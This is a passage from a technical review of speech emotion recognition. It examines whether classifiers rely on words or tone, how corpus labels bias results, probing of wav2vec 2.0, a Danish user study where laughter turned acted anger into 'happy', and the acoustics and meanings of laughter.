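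The results show that the words in MELD predict its labels at least as well as the sound features researchers have extracted so far. This may be partly because sitcom writers have to make the characters' feelings clear in the script. The results don't show whether words or tone would better predict the label when the two disagree. The acoustic system also isn't a pure measure of tone, since wav2vec 2.0 can encode words.

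Combei notes that the lexical approach wouldn't work on RAVDESS, where every sentence appears with every emotion. Someone who compared the two approaches only on RAVDESS would conclude that words are useless for recognising emotion, but using only MELD, they would conclude that words are at least as useful as sound.

### Who decides which answer is correct

A corpus can also favour one channel through its labels.

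| Corpus | What the speakers say | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | The same 2 sentences in every emotion | The actor's instruction |
| CREMA-D | The same 12 sentences in every emotion | The actor's instruction, or raters with sound, video or both |
| IEMOCAP | Scripted and improvised dialogue | Raters with sound and video |
| MELD | Sitcom dialogue | Raters with transcript and video |
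| MSP-Podcast | Podcast speech | Raters with sound only |

When clips are labeled with the emotion the actor was told to express, that emotion counts as correct even if nobody can hear it. When Livingstone and Russo played the spoken RAVDESS clips to listeners without video, the listeners chose the intended emotion 58% of the time at normal intensity and 67% at strong intensity. With video, the figures were 77% and 83%. A classifier that perfectly matched what people hear would therefore get many of the labels wrong.

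Raters who watch a video may base their answer on the speaker's face. *Stimulus Modality Matters* (Chou, Wu and Lee, 2024) studied this effect in CREMA-D, whose clips were rated from the voice alone, the face alone, and both together. Labels from both together agreed more closely with labels from the face alone (a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.805) than with labels from the voice alone (0.573). For one clip, four of the eight votes from the voice alone were for neutral and two were for anger, but with both voice and face, six of eight were for anger and none were for neutral.

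Chou and colleagues then trained WavLM on the audio with each set of labels. A model trained on voice-only labels had a macro-F1 of 0.712 on voice-only labels and 0.642 on audio-visual labels. A model trained on audio-visual labels scored 0.649 and 0.708, respectively. The recordings were the same each time. Chou and colleagues recommend training on voice-only labels, but their results support this only if the aim is to predict what listeners hear. A system that has to match the judgements of people who can also see the speaker does better with audio-visual labels.

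MELD began as a text corpus called EmotionLines, whose raters read only the transcripts. Poria and colleagues had three new raters relabel the utterances using the video. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.34 to 0.43, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The number of training utterances labelled "anger" rose from 524 to 1,109. Some of these previously had the vague label "non-neutral". For example, "This guy fell asleep!" became "anger" once the raters could see the speaker's face and hear his raised pitch. A classifier that follows the words would have an advantage on the original labels and lose part of it on the new ones.

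Researchers also discard clips on which the raters disagree. Pepino and colleagues did so, while noting that it isn't ideal, and *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) leaves out the MSP-Podcast clips labelled "mixed" because they had no clear majority. Conflict utterances seem especially likely to divide raters, since some will follow the words and others the tone. If so, this practice removes many of the examples that could teach a classifier to handle such conflicts.

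### Acted and natural speech

Acted speech may also sound different from natural speech. In *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion*, Dhamyal, Memon and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of network on acted speech from IEMOCAP and on natural speech from radio podcasts and television programmes. The network used the transcript to weight different parts of the recording. It gave more weight to vowels in acted speech and to consonants such as "s", "t" and "m" in natural speech. The differences were statistically significant for all four emotions. Accuracy was 72% on the acted speech and 52.4% on the natural speech.

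Dhamyal and colleagues conclude that acted speech is a poor substitute for natural speech. But they compared only one corpus of each kind, and the two also differ in recording conditions and raters. The accuracy on IEMOCAP may be too high, because they separated the test data by speaker and not by script. A network's emphasis on certain sounds is only indirect evidence of how the speech differs.

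Earlier studies that compared acted and natural emotion more directly disagree about whether listeners can tell them apart. Listeners in one study couldn't, while about 78% of listeners in another could do so from sound alone. Other studies found that the two differ in voice quality and prosody, and that acted speech tends to be more intense. A classifier trained on exaggerated performances may learn to rely on stronger vocal cues than ordinary speakers provide.

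*Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion* (2023) found that models generalised equally well from acted to natural speech and from natural to acted. This is some evidence that acted speech is not uniquely bad training material, although it could also mean that both transfers work poorly.

The corpora also differ from real use in the emotions they contain. Schuller and colleagues point out that full-blown disgust or sadness is rare in the situations where people would use these systems, while frustration and boredom are common. The field has been moving towards more realistic recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) is based on spontaneous speech, and *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) added more than 70 hours of conversation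 with ratings that follow the emotion from moment to moment.

Datasets of acted speech often use fixed sentences too, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. If a classifier trained on RAVDESS relies more on tone than one trained on MSP-Podcast, the cause could be the exaggerated voices, the repeated sentences or both. IEMOCAP offers a partial check because its speakers are actors but their words vary. In the stricter test by Pepino and colleagues, words and sound were about equally useful on IEMOCAP, so acting alone doesn't make the words useless to a classifier.

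## What a speech transformer takes from tone and from words

The words spoken in MSP-Podcast help predict its emotion labels, so a network trained on this corpus can improve its score by recognizing words in the audio. Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a speech transformer, on the corpus to rate a recording's arousal, dominance and valence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting model uses words to predict valence but hardly uses them for arousal.

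### How the model learns

The model's seven convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values, convert the raw sound wave into a vector (a list of numbers) for every 20 milliseconds. Its 24 transformer layers then update each vector using all the others, so the vector for one moment can reflect the whole recording.

During pre-training, the program masks some of the vectors before they reach the transformer layers, and the network learns to match each gap to the missing sound. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021), in *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings*, give the loss for a gap at time $t$ as

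$$L_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q \in Q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q)/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the network's output at the gap, $q_t$ is a simplified code for the missing sound, and $Q$ contains that code and several wrong ones. The function sim measures the similarity of two vectors, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The loss is small when the output is much closer to the right code than to the wrong ones.

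The wrong codes come from other gaps in the same recording, so anything constant throughout it, such as the speaker's identity, does little to help the network choose the right one. The neighbouring speech sounds are probably more useful. In "congratulations", for example, the sounds on either side of a missing "l" leave few other possibilities. A network can therefore learn a lot about the sounds of words without a transcript.

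The best network in the comparison by Wagner and colleagues was pre-trained on 63,000 hours of English, mostly audiobooks. They added a small output network that takes the average of the final layer's vectors over time as input. They trained this network and the transformer layers together on 62 hours of MSP-Podcast to maximise the CCC between the predictions and the listeners' ratings. The release they used had about 84 hours, including 21 hours for testing.

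On the test recordings, the model scored 0.745 for arousal, 0.634 for dominance and 0.635 for valence. An older convolutional network without pre-training scored 0.658, 0.564 and 0.248, so valence improved by far the most. That improvement depended on pre-training. When Wagner and colleagues trained the same transformer from random starting values, it scored 0.624 for arousal but only 0.123 for valence.

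### The same words in a neutral voice

In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this performance came from words. They transcribed the test recordings with a speech recogniser and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud. The synthetic voice rises and falls with sentence structure, but the synthesiser has no information about the original speaker's emotion, so any success at predicting the original ratings must come from the words.

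They ran the same test on a "frozen" version of the model, in which the transformer layers kept their pre-trained values and only the output layer was trained on MSP-Podcast. The table gives the CCC for each version.

| Test audio | Model | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | Fine-tuned | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Original recordings | Frozen | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.400 |
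| Neutral synthetic voice | Fine-tuned | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.386 |
| Neutral synthetic voice | Frozen | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

The published version of this table swaps the dominance and valence scores for the original recordings, so the frozen model appears to score 0.592 for valence. The figures come from Wagner and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning raised the valence score by 0.235 and the dominance score by only 0.042. These gains are consistent with a frozen valence score of 0.400 but not 0.592.

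Without the speakers' tone, the fine-tuned model lost almost all its ability to predict arousal and dominance. Its valence score of 0.386 was still about as high as the 0.377 an earlier system achieved on original recordings. The ratio of 0.386 to 0.635, or 61%, does not measure how much of the model's valence performance comes from words. The speech recogniser got about a third of the words wrong, which probably lowered the score, and the synthetic voice was unlike the podcast speech in the training data. Words and tone also carry overlapping information in ordinary speech, so either may be enough for the same prediction.

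Words may have some influence on the arousal predictions despite the score of 0.041, because a uniformly neutral voice makes the predictions similar to one another, which lowers the CCC. Predictions with the same average as the ratings but a tenth of their spread would have a CCC of only 0.06 even if their correlation with the ratings were 0.3. But other evidence suggests that words add little to arousal prediction. When Wagner and colleagues added text features from automatic transcripts to seven fine-tuned speech transformers, the arousal scores of all seven fell slightly.

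The frozen model's failure on the synthetic voice is more surprising. The same pre-trained network becomes an excellent speech recogniser with very little further training, so it must contain information about words. But an output layer that uses only the average of the final vectors apparently can't extract their sentiment. The frozen model's valence score of 0.400 on the original recordings therefore probably reflects tone. Fine-tuning raised that score to 0.635 and also made the model sensitive to words, which suggests that words account for much of the gain, though some of it may come from better use of tone.

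In a similar test with a different synthesiser, Wagner and colleagues compared eight networks on valence. The last column of the table shows how much the score on the original recordings changed when they added text features.

| Network | Pre-training language | Original recordings | Synthetic voice | Change with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | None | 0.248 | −0.003 | Not tested |
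| wav2vec 2.0 base | English | 0.482 | 0.269 | +0.098 |
| HuBERT base | English | 0.532 | 0.378 | +0.030 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | English | 0.421 | 0.045 | +0.101 |
| HuBERT large | English | 0.636 | 0.465 | −0.042 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, robust | English | 0.635 | 0.426 | −0.025 |
| wav2vec 2.0, VoxPopuli | 23 languages | 0.448 | 0.217 | +0.103 |
| wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R | 128 languages | 0.359 | 0.031 | +0.176 |

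The networks that predicted valence well from the original recordings also tended to do so from the synthetic voice, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two scores across the eight networks. The two best networks gained nothing from a transcript, presumably because they had already extracted the useful information about words from the sound. XLS-R had by far the most pre-training data but gained the most from a transcript, so the amount of data matters less than whether the network has learned enough about the test language.

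### How the model responds to "not"

To see which words mattered, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used CheckList, a toolkit that generates test sentences from templates. The sentences are about air travel, such as "That was a dreadful flight", and one neutral synthetic voice read them all. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average valence predictions.

| Type of word | Alone | In a sentence | In a negated sentence |
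|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ("dreadful") | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.372 |
| Neutral ("commercial") | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.450 |
| Positive ("excellent") | 0.588 | 0.692 | 0.509 |

Changing a negative word to a positive one in the same sentence raised predicted valence by about 0.3, or 1.8 points on the listeners' seven-point scale. Predicted arousal and dominance hardly changed. The frozen model barely responded to any of these words.

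Adding "not" to sentences with negative adjectives, such as one about a dreadful flight, lowered the average prediction from 0.395 to 0.372, although it should have made them less negative. That drop was not statistically significant, and neither was the larger drop for positive words, but the drop for neutral words was. Adding "really", which should strengthen the adjective, or "somewhat", which should weaken it, made no reliable difference.

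Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model learned a crude association between negation and low valence. In the training data, clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.142), so a model that treats "not" as a mildly negative word does a little better on average but makes systematic errors. On the original test recordings, the model tended to rate clips with more negations too low.

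They also looked for this effect inside the network. For each transformer layer, they trained a small network, called a probe, to recover properties of the recording from that layer's vectors, and compared the probes' errors before and after fine-tuning. The error fell by 70% for the number of negations and rose by 150% for the clip's duration. The number of words also became harder to recover from the middle layers. Most other properties, including average pitch, were about as easy to recover as before. Fine-tuning seems to have made negations more prominent without removing the information about pitch.

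Tone dominates this model's arousal predictions but only partly determines its valence predictions. This matters most when the model has to distinguish anger from happiness. If a speaker shouts "Well done, now we're both trapped", the model can recognise the excitement from tone alone, but the words also affect whether it rates the mood as positive or negative. Wagner and colleagues warn that this could cause errors with irony. Neither study measured how often such errors occur, because the synthetic voice was always neutral and never conflicted with the words.

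### Pitch in the lower layers, words higher up

Valence also needs more of the network than arousal does. Wagner and colleagues removed transformer layers from the top of the pre-trained model and fine-tuned what was left. With only the bottom six of the 24 layers, arousal still reached 0.730, but valence fell to 0.416. With 12 layers, the scores were 0.744 and 0.638, as good as with all 24. They released this 12-layer version for other researchers to use.

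In a related experiment, *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (Sampath, Tavernor and Mower Provost, 2025) fine-tuned only the last few layers of a smaller, 12-layer wav2vec 2.0. Fine-tuning just the last layer gave 0.622 for arousal and 0.458 for valence. Fine-tuning the last three gave 0.648 and 0.565, about the same as fine-tuning all 12. Only the improvement in valence was significant.

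Valence also benefits more than arousal from additional training data. When trained on a quarter of the MSP-Podcast training set, the 12-layer version of Wagner and colleagues' model lost 0.019 on arousal and 0.080 on valence. They attribute the larger drop in valence to vocabulary, since more clips give the network more chances to learn which words go with which emotions.

A study of where networks store pitch and speech sounds helps to explain the results on layers. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and tested every layer with probes. F0 in hertz was easiest to recover from the first layer. In wav2vec 2.0, a probe on the lowest layers explained about 92% of the variation in F0, compared with 68–77% in the middle layers. Phonemes,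 the speech sounds that distinguish words, were easiest to identify from the eighth layer of wav2vec 2.0 and from layers 7 to 10 of HuBERT.

The middle layers keep some information about pitch. Tanibata and colleagues also trained probes to classify whether the pitch at each moment was above or below the speaker's own median. The probes were about equally accurate at every layer, even for speakers not in their training data. This relative pitch is more useful for recognising emotion than F0 in hertz. The network therefore seems to correct partly for the speaker's usual pitch, using only a single recording.

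If emotional words become available only after several layers of processing, a six-layer network should predict arousal well and valence badly, as Wagner and colleagues found. The match is only approximate because their model is twice as deep and identifying phonemes falls far short of understanding words. Deeper layers could also improve valence prediction by combining vocal cues in more complex ways.

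### Does the split between arousal and valence still hold?

*Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen, 2026) supports the split in Finnish. It predicted listeners' ratings of interviews and monologues. Its sound features came from eGeMAPS and from ExHuBERT, an emotion model whose training data had no Finnish. ExHuBERT is therefore unlikely to have recognised emotional words, which makes it a cleaner measure of tone than the English models.

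| Input | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.196 | 0.266 |
| Sound | 0.686 | 0.213 |
| Best combination | 0.688 | 0.428 |

For arousal, sound alone did as well as the best combination. For valence, text and sound were each weak alone but much better together. The best combinations also included the listeners' rating on the other scale (arousal when predicting valence, for example), which a real system wouldn't have. On average, adding that rating raised the valence score by about 0.03, so it probably explains a small part of the improvement.

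Newer systems have narrowed the gap in accuracy between arousal and valence. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) describes the system that won the arousal, valence and dominance task at Interspeech 2025, with 0.683 for arousal and 0.642 for valence. One of its comparison models, based on WavLM alone, did better on valence (0.599) than on arousal (0.534). Adding text features and rebalancing the training data raised valence to 0.619 and arousal to 0.610. The larger gain in arousal is weak evidence that words help predict it, because the two changes were made together. A high valence score from audio is no longer a sign that a system interprets tone well, since the system may be recognising words.

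### What newer encoders keep, and what classifiers use

Training a speech encoder to recognise words can make it worse at recognising emotion. In an early example from 2021, Pepino and colleagues compared the pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 with a version fine-tuned for speech recognition. They kept each network frozen and trained a small classifier on a weighted average of its layers, giving the most weight to the middle ones. The fine-tuned version was 3.4 percentage points worse on IEMOCAP and 15.6 points worse on RAVDESS. They suggest that it had lost information about pitch, which speech recognition may not need. The larger drop on RAVDESS fits this explanation, because only the voice distinguishes the emotions there.

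*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) found a similar trade-off and a way to reverse it. Adding recordings of isolated words to the training of a general audio model raised its accuracy at spotting keywords by 76 points but lowered its accuracy on RAVDESS from 34.8% to 21.1%. A short period of further training on CREMA-D, which uses fixed sentences, then raised the RAVDESS score to more than 50% and lowered keyword accuracy by about five points. The model evidently had room for both kinds of information. It had lost the emotional information because the training on isolated words did not require it.

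An encoder can learn to transcribe speech without losing prosody. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether WavLM, HuBERT, Whisper and the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio represent how strongly a speaker emphasises each word. Classifiers built on each frozen encoder picked the correct level of emphasis, out of three, for about 84% of the words. The best text model reached 68.1% on the same words, since emphasis depends partly on the reader. For sentences recorded by two people, the Whisper classifier's predictions matched the emphasis in the recording it was given on 80% of the words and the emphasis in the other person's recording on 66%. Whisper therefore keeps these differences between readers, even though it was trained for transcription and translation.

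The evidence for emotional prosody is similar to that for emphasis. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) recovered emotional prosody from the Whisper-based encoders of three audio language models, but hardly at all from the encoder of a fourth, Phi-4. It is often easiest to recover from the middle layers of a network. When Combei tested each layer of a 48-layer wav2vec 2.0 on MELD, weighted F1 peaked at 48.9% in layer 26 and fell to 42.4% in the last.

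When an encoder captures both tone and words, a classifier that uses its output can draw on either or both. Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, devised a way to find out which the classifier uses. They trained classifiers on RAVDESS but left out the combination of sentence and emotion in the test clip. If the test clip was an angry "Kids are talking by the door", for example, the only angry training clips were of the sentence about dogs, while the kids sentence appeared in every emotion except anger. This would not hinder a classifier that used only tone, but one that also used the sentence would wrongly learn that the kids sentence is never angry.

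Classifiers built on WavLM and on emotion2vec, an encoder designed for emotion, were the most accurate in ordinary tests on RAVDESS, but they did very poorly on the missing combinations. The two RAVDESS sentences have no emotional meaning, so these classifiers must have learned an accidental link between a sentence and its labels. Hand-chosen pitch and energy features from eGeMAPS were among the best on the missing combinations, and their scores changed little between tests. Meza and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using WavLM's output could identify, with 100% accuracy, which of 16 sentences a synthetic voice had spoken.

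Removing the words from the input reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Meza and colleagues trained encoders on pitch, energy and voicing alone, and a classifier could still identify the sentence 41% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Sentences differ in rhythm and melody, so even a purely prosodic representation contains clues to the words. Such a representation also leaves out useful evidence. In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content* (2025), an encoder trained only on prosody was useful for classifying emotion but less accurate than encoders trained on the full speech signal.

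## When laughter overrides acted anger

In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) tested the valence and arousal model of Wagner and colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark, with participants who could watch its output. Several participants started laughing while they acted anger, apparently because they found the task funny, and the system showed "happy". Borre and colleagues take this as a sign that tone can affect such a system's output more than words do. But the words in their study were neutral, so the laughter overrode the speakers' intention to sound angry rather than the meaning of their words.

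### Twenty-four speakers and a target on a screen

The participants were 12 teenagers aged 15 to 19 and 12 adults aged 55 to 82, all native Danish speakers. Each sat at a laptop that showed a plot of valence against arousal, with a target for one of four emotions (happy, angry, sad or calm). The model's prediction appeared as a point on the same plot, and the participant said a sentence to try to make the point hit the target.

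Everyone attempted each emotion four times, twice in English and then twice in Danish, which makes 16 recordings per person and 384 in all. The sentence was always "It is time to get ready" or its Danish equivalent. The researchers measured the error of each attempt as the straight-line distance between the prediction and the target:

$$d = \sqrt{(V_{\text{pred}} - V_{\text{target}})^2 + (A_{\text{pred}} - A_{\text{target}})^2}$$

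Many participants found this unnatural. Teenagers called it "strange" and "awkward", and people in both groups said it was hard to express an emotion they weren't feeling. One participant with acting experience did better than the others on all four emotions.

### How far anger is from happiness

The target for anger was at a valence of −0.3 and an arousal of +0.4, and the target for happiness was at +0.4 and +0.3. (Borre and colleagues list these coordinates for their pilot study and mention no change for the main one.) The distance between them is

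$$\sqrt{(0.4 + 0.3)^2 + (0.3 - 0.4)^2} = \sqrt{0.49 + 0.01} \approx 0.71$$

Almost all of that distance is in valence. If a speaker matches the arousal of anger exactly but the predicted valence is 0.36 too high, the predicted point is closer to happiness than to anger.

The table gives the mean errors. The last column shows the error of an imaginary program that ignores the voice and always puts the point at the centre of the display, where valence and arousal are both 0.

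| Target | Teenagers, English | Adults, English | Teenagers, Danish | Adults, Danish | Always the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.504 | 0.590 | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.500 |
| Happy | 0.472 | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.500 |
| Sad | 0.396 | 0.372 | 0.285 | 0.372 | 0.500 |
| Calm | 0.409 | 0.465 | 0.492 | 0.470 | 0.632 |

For anger in English, the mean error was 71% of the distance between the anger and happiness targets for teenagers and 83% for adults. An error of that size toward happiness would put the point much closer to happiness than to anger. But the averages don't show the direction of the errors, so some may have come from voices that sounded too flat.

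On English anger, the real system did no better than the imaginary program, whose point never moves. It did clearly better on sadness and calm, although its sadness scores may be higher partly because it also placed silence in the sad quadrant. The system therefore had trouble recognising acted anger in general, and laughter was not the only cause of its errors. Some participants noticed that it confused happy with angry, and one complained that it answered "sad or calm" when they raised their voice in anger.

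Borre and colleagues mention the recordings with laughter in their discussion of limitations. They did not count these recordings, give their coordinates, or report how often a laugh led to some other answer. "Several participants" out of 24 could mean three or ten. Researchers are also more likely to remember a laugh that turned anger into happiness than one that made no difference. To measure the effect, they would have to record the same speakers acting anger with and without laughter and compare the predicted valence.

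### Did tone beat the words?

"It is time to get ready" fits a happy speaker about as well as an angry one, so even a system that gave words far more weight than tone could have classified the speech here as "happy".

Borre and colleagues used emotional sentences in a pilot study with 12 adults over 55. Each participant said the neutral sentence in all four emotions, plus one sentence written for each emotion, such as "Why does this keep happening" for anger and "Unfortunately, I failed my exam today" for sadness. They report, without giving figures, that the model showed no notable difference between the two kinds of sentence, and they dropped the emotional ones from the main study.

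Even with figures, the pilot could not have settled the question, because the emotional words always matched the emotion the speaker was trying to express. Nobody said "I failed my exam today" in a happy voice, for example. The pilot could therefore show at most whether matching words help. Some participants also had trouble pronouncing "unfortunately" and "available", which might have hidden a benefit.

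Other evidence suggests that emotional words would have made a difference. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested a version of this model with a neutral synthetic voice, replacing a negative adjective with a positive one raised predicted valence by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Borre and colleagues stretched that scale evenly to run from −1 to 1, the same change would move the point on their display by 0.6, most of the way from anger to happiness. For furious words spoken with a laugh, the point might therefore have been anywhere between the two.

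### What the Danish recordings can show

Borre and colleagues' second argument for the importance of tone is that their model, which learned from English speech, seemed to do about as well in Danish. This suggests that it responds to sounds the two languages share. But the sentence was neutral in both languages, so understanding the English version would hardly have helped, and a model that relied heavily on words could have done equally well in both.

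It also isn't clear that the model did equally well in English and Danish. The paper states that neither age nor language had a significant effect, but none of its eight published tests compares the two languages. All eight compare teenagers with adults, four in English and four in Danish.

The means in the table differ at least as much by language as by age. The adults' error for anger was 0.155 lower in Danish than in English, while the largest difference between the age groups is 0.087. The proper test would compare each person's English and Danish recordings, but the published figures don't allow that. A rougher test, which treats the two languages as coming from different speakers, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the teenagers' calm recordings and about 0.06 for the adults' angry ones. With eight such comparisons, one result below 0.05 could easily be luck, so this isn't enough evidence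 to claim a language effect.

The recording order is another problem, because the speakers always attempted English first and so had already had some practice when they attempted Danish.

The statistical tests comparing the age groups don't establish that the two groups performed equally. A p-value above 0.05 means only that a difference of the observed size would not be surprising if the groups were equal. In English, the adults' mean error for anger was 0.086 higher than the teenagers'. With 12 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.08 to +0.25. The adults may have done slightly better than the teenagers, or worse by as much as a third of the distance between anger and happiness. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.086 would have required about 80 people in each group.

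To find evidence of equality, researchers first choose the largest difference they would still consider unimportant, say 0.1, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval for English anger extends outside that range.

### What a laugh does to the sound

Szameitat describes laughter as repeated syllables on a staccato outward breath, each usually an "h" followed by a vowel. Its pitch is typically much higher than that of speech. *The Bonds of Laughter* (2010) gives a mean F0 of 272 hertz for men and 405 hertz for women, with standard deviations of 148 and 193. The actress Yildirim and colleagues recorded averaged 237 hertz in her happy speech, far below the mean for women's laughter.

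Laughter can reach even higher pitches. Szameitat cites a maximum of 2,083 hertz from *The acoustic features of human laughter* (Bachorowski, Smoski and Owren, 2001), which analysed 1,024 bouts of laughter from 97 young adults watching funny videos. The eGeMAPS pitch tracker searches only up to 1,000 hertz, so it would miss the pitch of a laugh that high or mistake it for a lower one.

A speaker can also laugh during a word, producing a speech-laugh. Erickson, Menezes and Sakakibara (2009), in *Are you laughing, smiling or crying?*, studied speech-laughs in a telephone conversation by a single speaker, Erickson herself, an American woman. In words with an "o" vowel, her F0 averaged 298 hertz when she laughed or smiled and 190 hertz in neutral speech, a difference of almost eight semitones. In a typical laughed word, the vowel broke into three bursts of energy, although the jaw opened only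 once.

The researchers then played single words to 79 students. The students heard the four laughed words as happy 81–95% of the time, but the four words she said with a smile only 17–48% of the time. High pitch can't be the only reason the laughed words sounded happy, because her sad words, some of which she said while crying, also had a raised F0 of 243 hertz.

Speech-laughs in ordinary conversation can be less dramatic. In *Automatic Recognition of Affective Laughter in Spontaneous Dyadic Interactions from Audiovisual Signals*, Kantharaju, Ringeval and Besacier (2018) examined laughter in RECOLA, a set of French video calls in which pairs of people discussed how to survive in the wilderness. After adjusting for differences between speakers, they found that speech-laughs were about 0.4 standard deviations higher in pitch than speech, but only about 0.1 louder. Laughs without words were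 quieter than speech.

Rhythm may be a better clue than either. In *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction*, Batliner, Steidl and colleagues (2019) looked for features that distinguish laughter from speech in the recordings of German children with a robot dog. Many of the most useful features described how the sound repeatedly alternates between voiced and unvoiced, and how its spectrum changes as it does.

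Speech-laughs are still easy to miss. Batliner and colleagues trained a classifier to sort short stretches of sound into words, speech-laughs and laughter. It recognised only 40 of 98 speech-laughs and mistook 44 for ordinary words. Kantharaju and colleagues had more success with adults. Their classifier used eGeMAPS and separated speech-laughs from speech with an average recall of 93%.

Studies disagree about how laughter changes formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. According to *Improved I-vector-based Speaker Recognition for Utterances with Speaker Generated Non-speech sounds* (2017), formant frequencies rise from speech to speech-laugh to laughter, but Erickson and colleagues cite an earlier study that found they fall in that order. A wide-open mouth raises the first formant, while a lowered larynx lowers the others, so different ways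 of laughing might explain both results.

A laugh can also take up a good part of a short recording. The speech-laughs in the robot-dog recordings lasted half a second on average, and "It is time to get ready" takes perhaps two seconds to say. Wagner and colleagues' model averages its final vectors over time, so half a second of laughter in that sentence would directly supply about a quarter of the average.

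### Why a laugh counts as evidence of happiness

Unlike pitch and loudness, laughter changes perceived valence more than perceived arousal. On RECOLA's scales from −1 to 1, raters gave speech-laughs an average valence of 0.33 and an average arousal of 0.18. Speech without laughter averaged 0.10 on both scales. The recordings include video, so smiles may have contributed to the valence ratings.

A shift of 0.23 is too small to move a prediction from the Aalborg study's anger target to its happiness target. But it could easily change the predicted emotion if the speaker's anger was unconvincing, as amateur acting often is.

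Laughter has a larger effect when several people laugh at once. In three-person conversations, *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026) found that each additional person laughing was associated with a rise of 0.323 in the group's rated valence and 0.245 in its arousal. The mixed-valence label averaged 0.16 when one or two people laughed and 0.06 when all three did, so a laugh that nobody else joins is a less reliable sign of a happy group.

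In the robot-dog recordings, five raters labelled every word, and a word received a label if at least three agreed. Speech-laughs made up 49 of the 101 words labelled "joyful" but only 2 of the 84 labelled "angry", a likelihood ratio of about 20. With only two speech-laughs among the angry words, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 80. The raters also heard the laughs, so the ratio describes how people label laughing speech, not necessarily what the children felt. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the same association.

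Acted recordings can make the association between laughter and positive emotion look perfect. *Recognizing Emotions in Spoken Dialogue with Acoustic and Lexical Cues* (Tian, 2018) compared laughter in IEMOCAP, whose speakers are actors, with laughter in AVEC2012, a set of spontaneous conversations with virtual characters. Laughter occurred in 11.9% of the AVEC2012 utterances, but in only 2.4% of the improvised and 0.9% of the scripted utterances in IEMOCAP. No low-valence utterance in IEMOCAP contained laughter, but some in AVEC2012 did. A classifier trained only on IEMOCAP would have no examples of unhappy laughter.

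### Nervous, mocking and helpless laughter

Tian describes two of the unhappy laughs. In one conversation, Spike, a virtual character designed to be rude, accused a woman of breaking the rules. She laughed, told him to shut up and suggested that he stuff his head in a box. In another, a man talking to a gloomy character realised how much he missed his family, and laughed as he admitted that he wasn't cheerful. Tian interprets the first laugh as a taunt and the second as embarrassment.

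Illness can also change what laughter means. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), a set of emotion labels for recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease, includes laughs that cover up difficulty communicating. Its annotators labelled happy laughter with rising intonation "joy" and helpless laughter with a falling tone "sadness". A system that treated every laugh as happy would misjudge patients when they were struggling.

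How often laughter is negative depends on the situation. Forman, Thiel and colleagues showed 30 people videos meant to be amusing, frustrating or uncomfortable, and asked them how they felt after each one (*Capturing Laughter and Smiles under Genuine Amusement vs. Negative Emotion*). Gupta, Nath and colleagues labelled the laughs in 92 counselling sessions about alcohol and drug use (*Laughter Valence Prediction in Motivational Interviewing based on Lexical and Acoustic Cues*).

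| Recordings | Laughs | Positive | Negative | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children with a robot dog (Batliner and colleagues) | 98 | 50% | 2% | Raters |
| Reactions to videos (Forman and colleagues) | 207 | 82% | 6% | The person laughing |
| Counselling sessions (Gupta and colleagues) | 1,291 | 20% | 7% | Two of the researchers |

Most of the remaining laughs were neutral or had no clear label. In the counselling sessions, 73% were neutral, and many of these kept the conversation going. Negative laughs were a minority everywhere, but the ratio of positive to negative varied widely and was only 124 to 87 for the clients in counselling. Treating a laugh as a sign of happiness would usually be right for someone watching comedy, but would often be wrong for someone discussing their addiction.

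### Can a classifier tell the laughs apart?

If happy and unhappy laughs sounded different, a classifier could learn to distinguish them, as people seem able to do to some extent. Devillers and Vidrascu, in *Positive and Negative emotional states behind the laughs in spontaneous spoken dialogs*, found that listeners could tell positive laughs from negative ones and more often heard unvoiced laughs, which have no vibration of the vocal folds, as negative.

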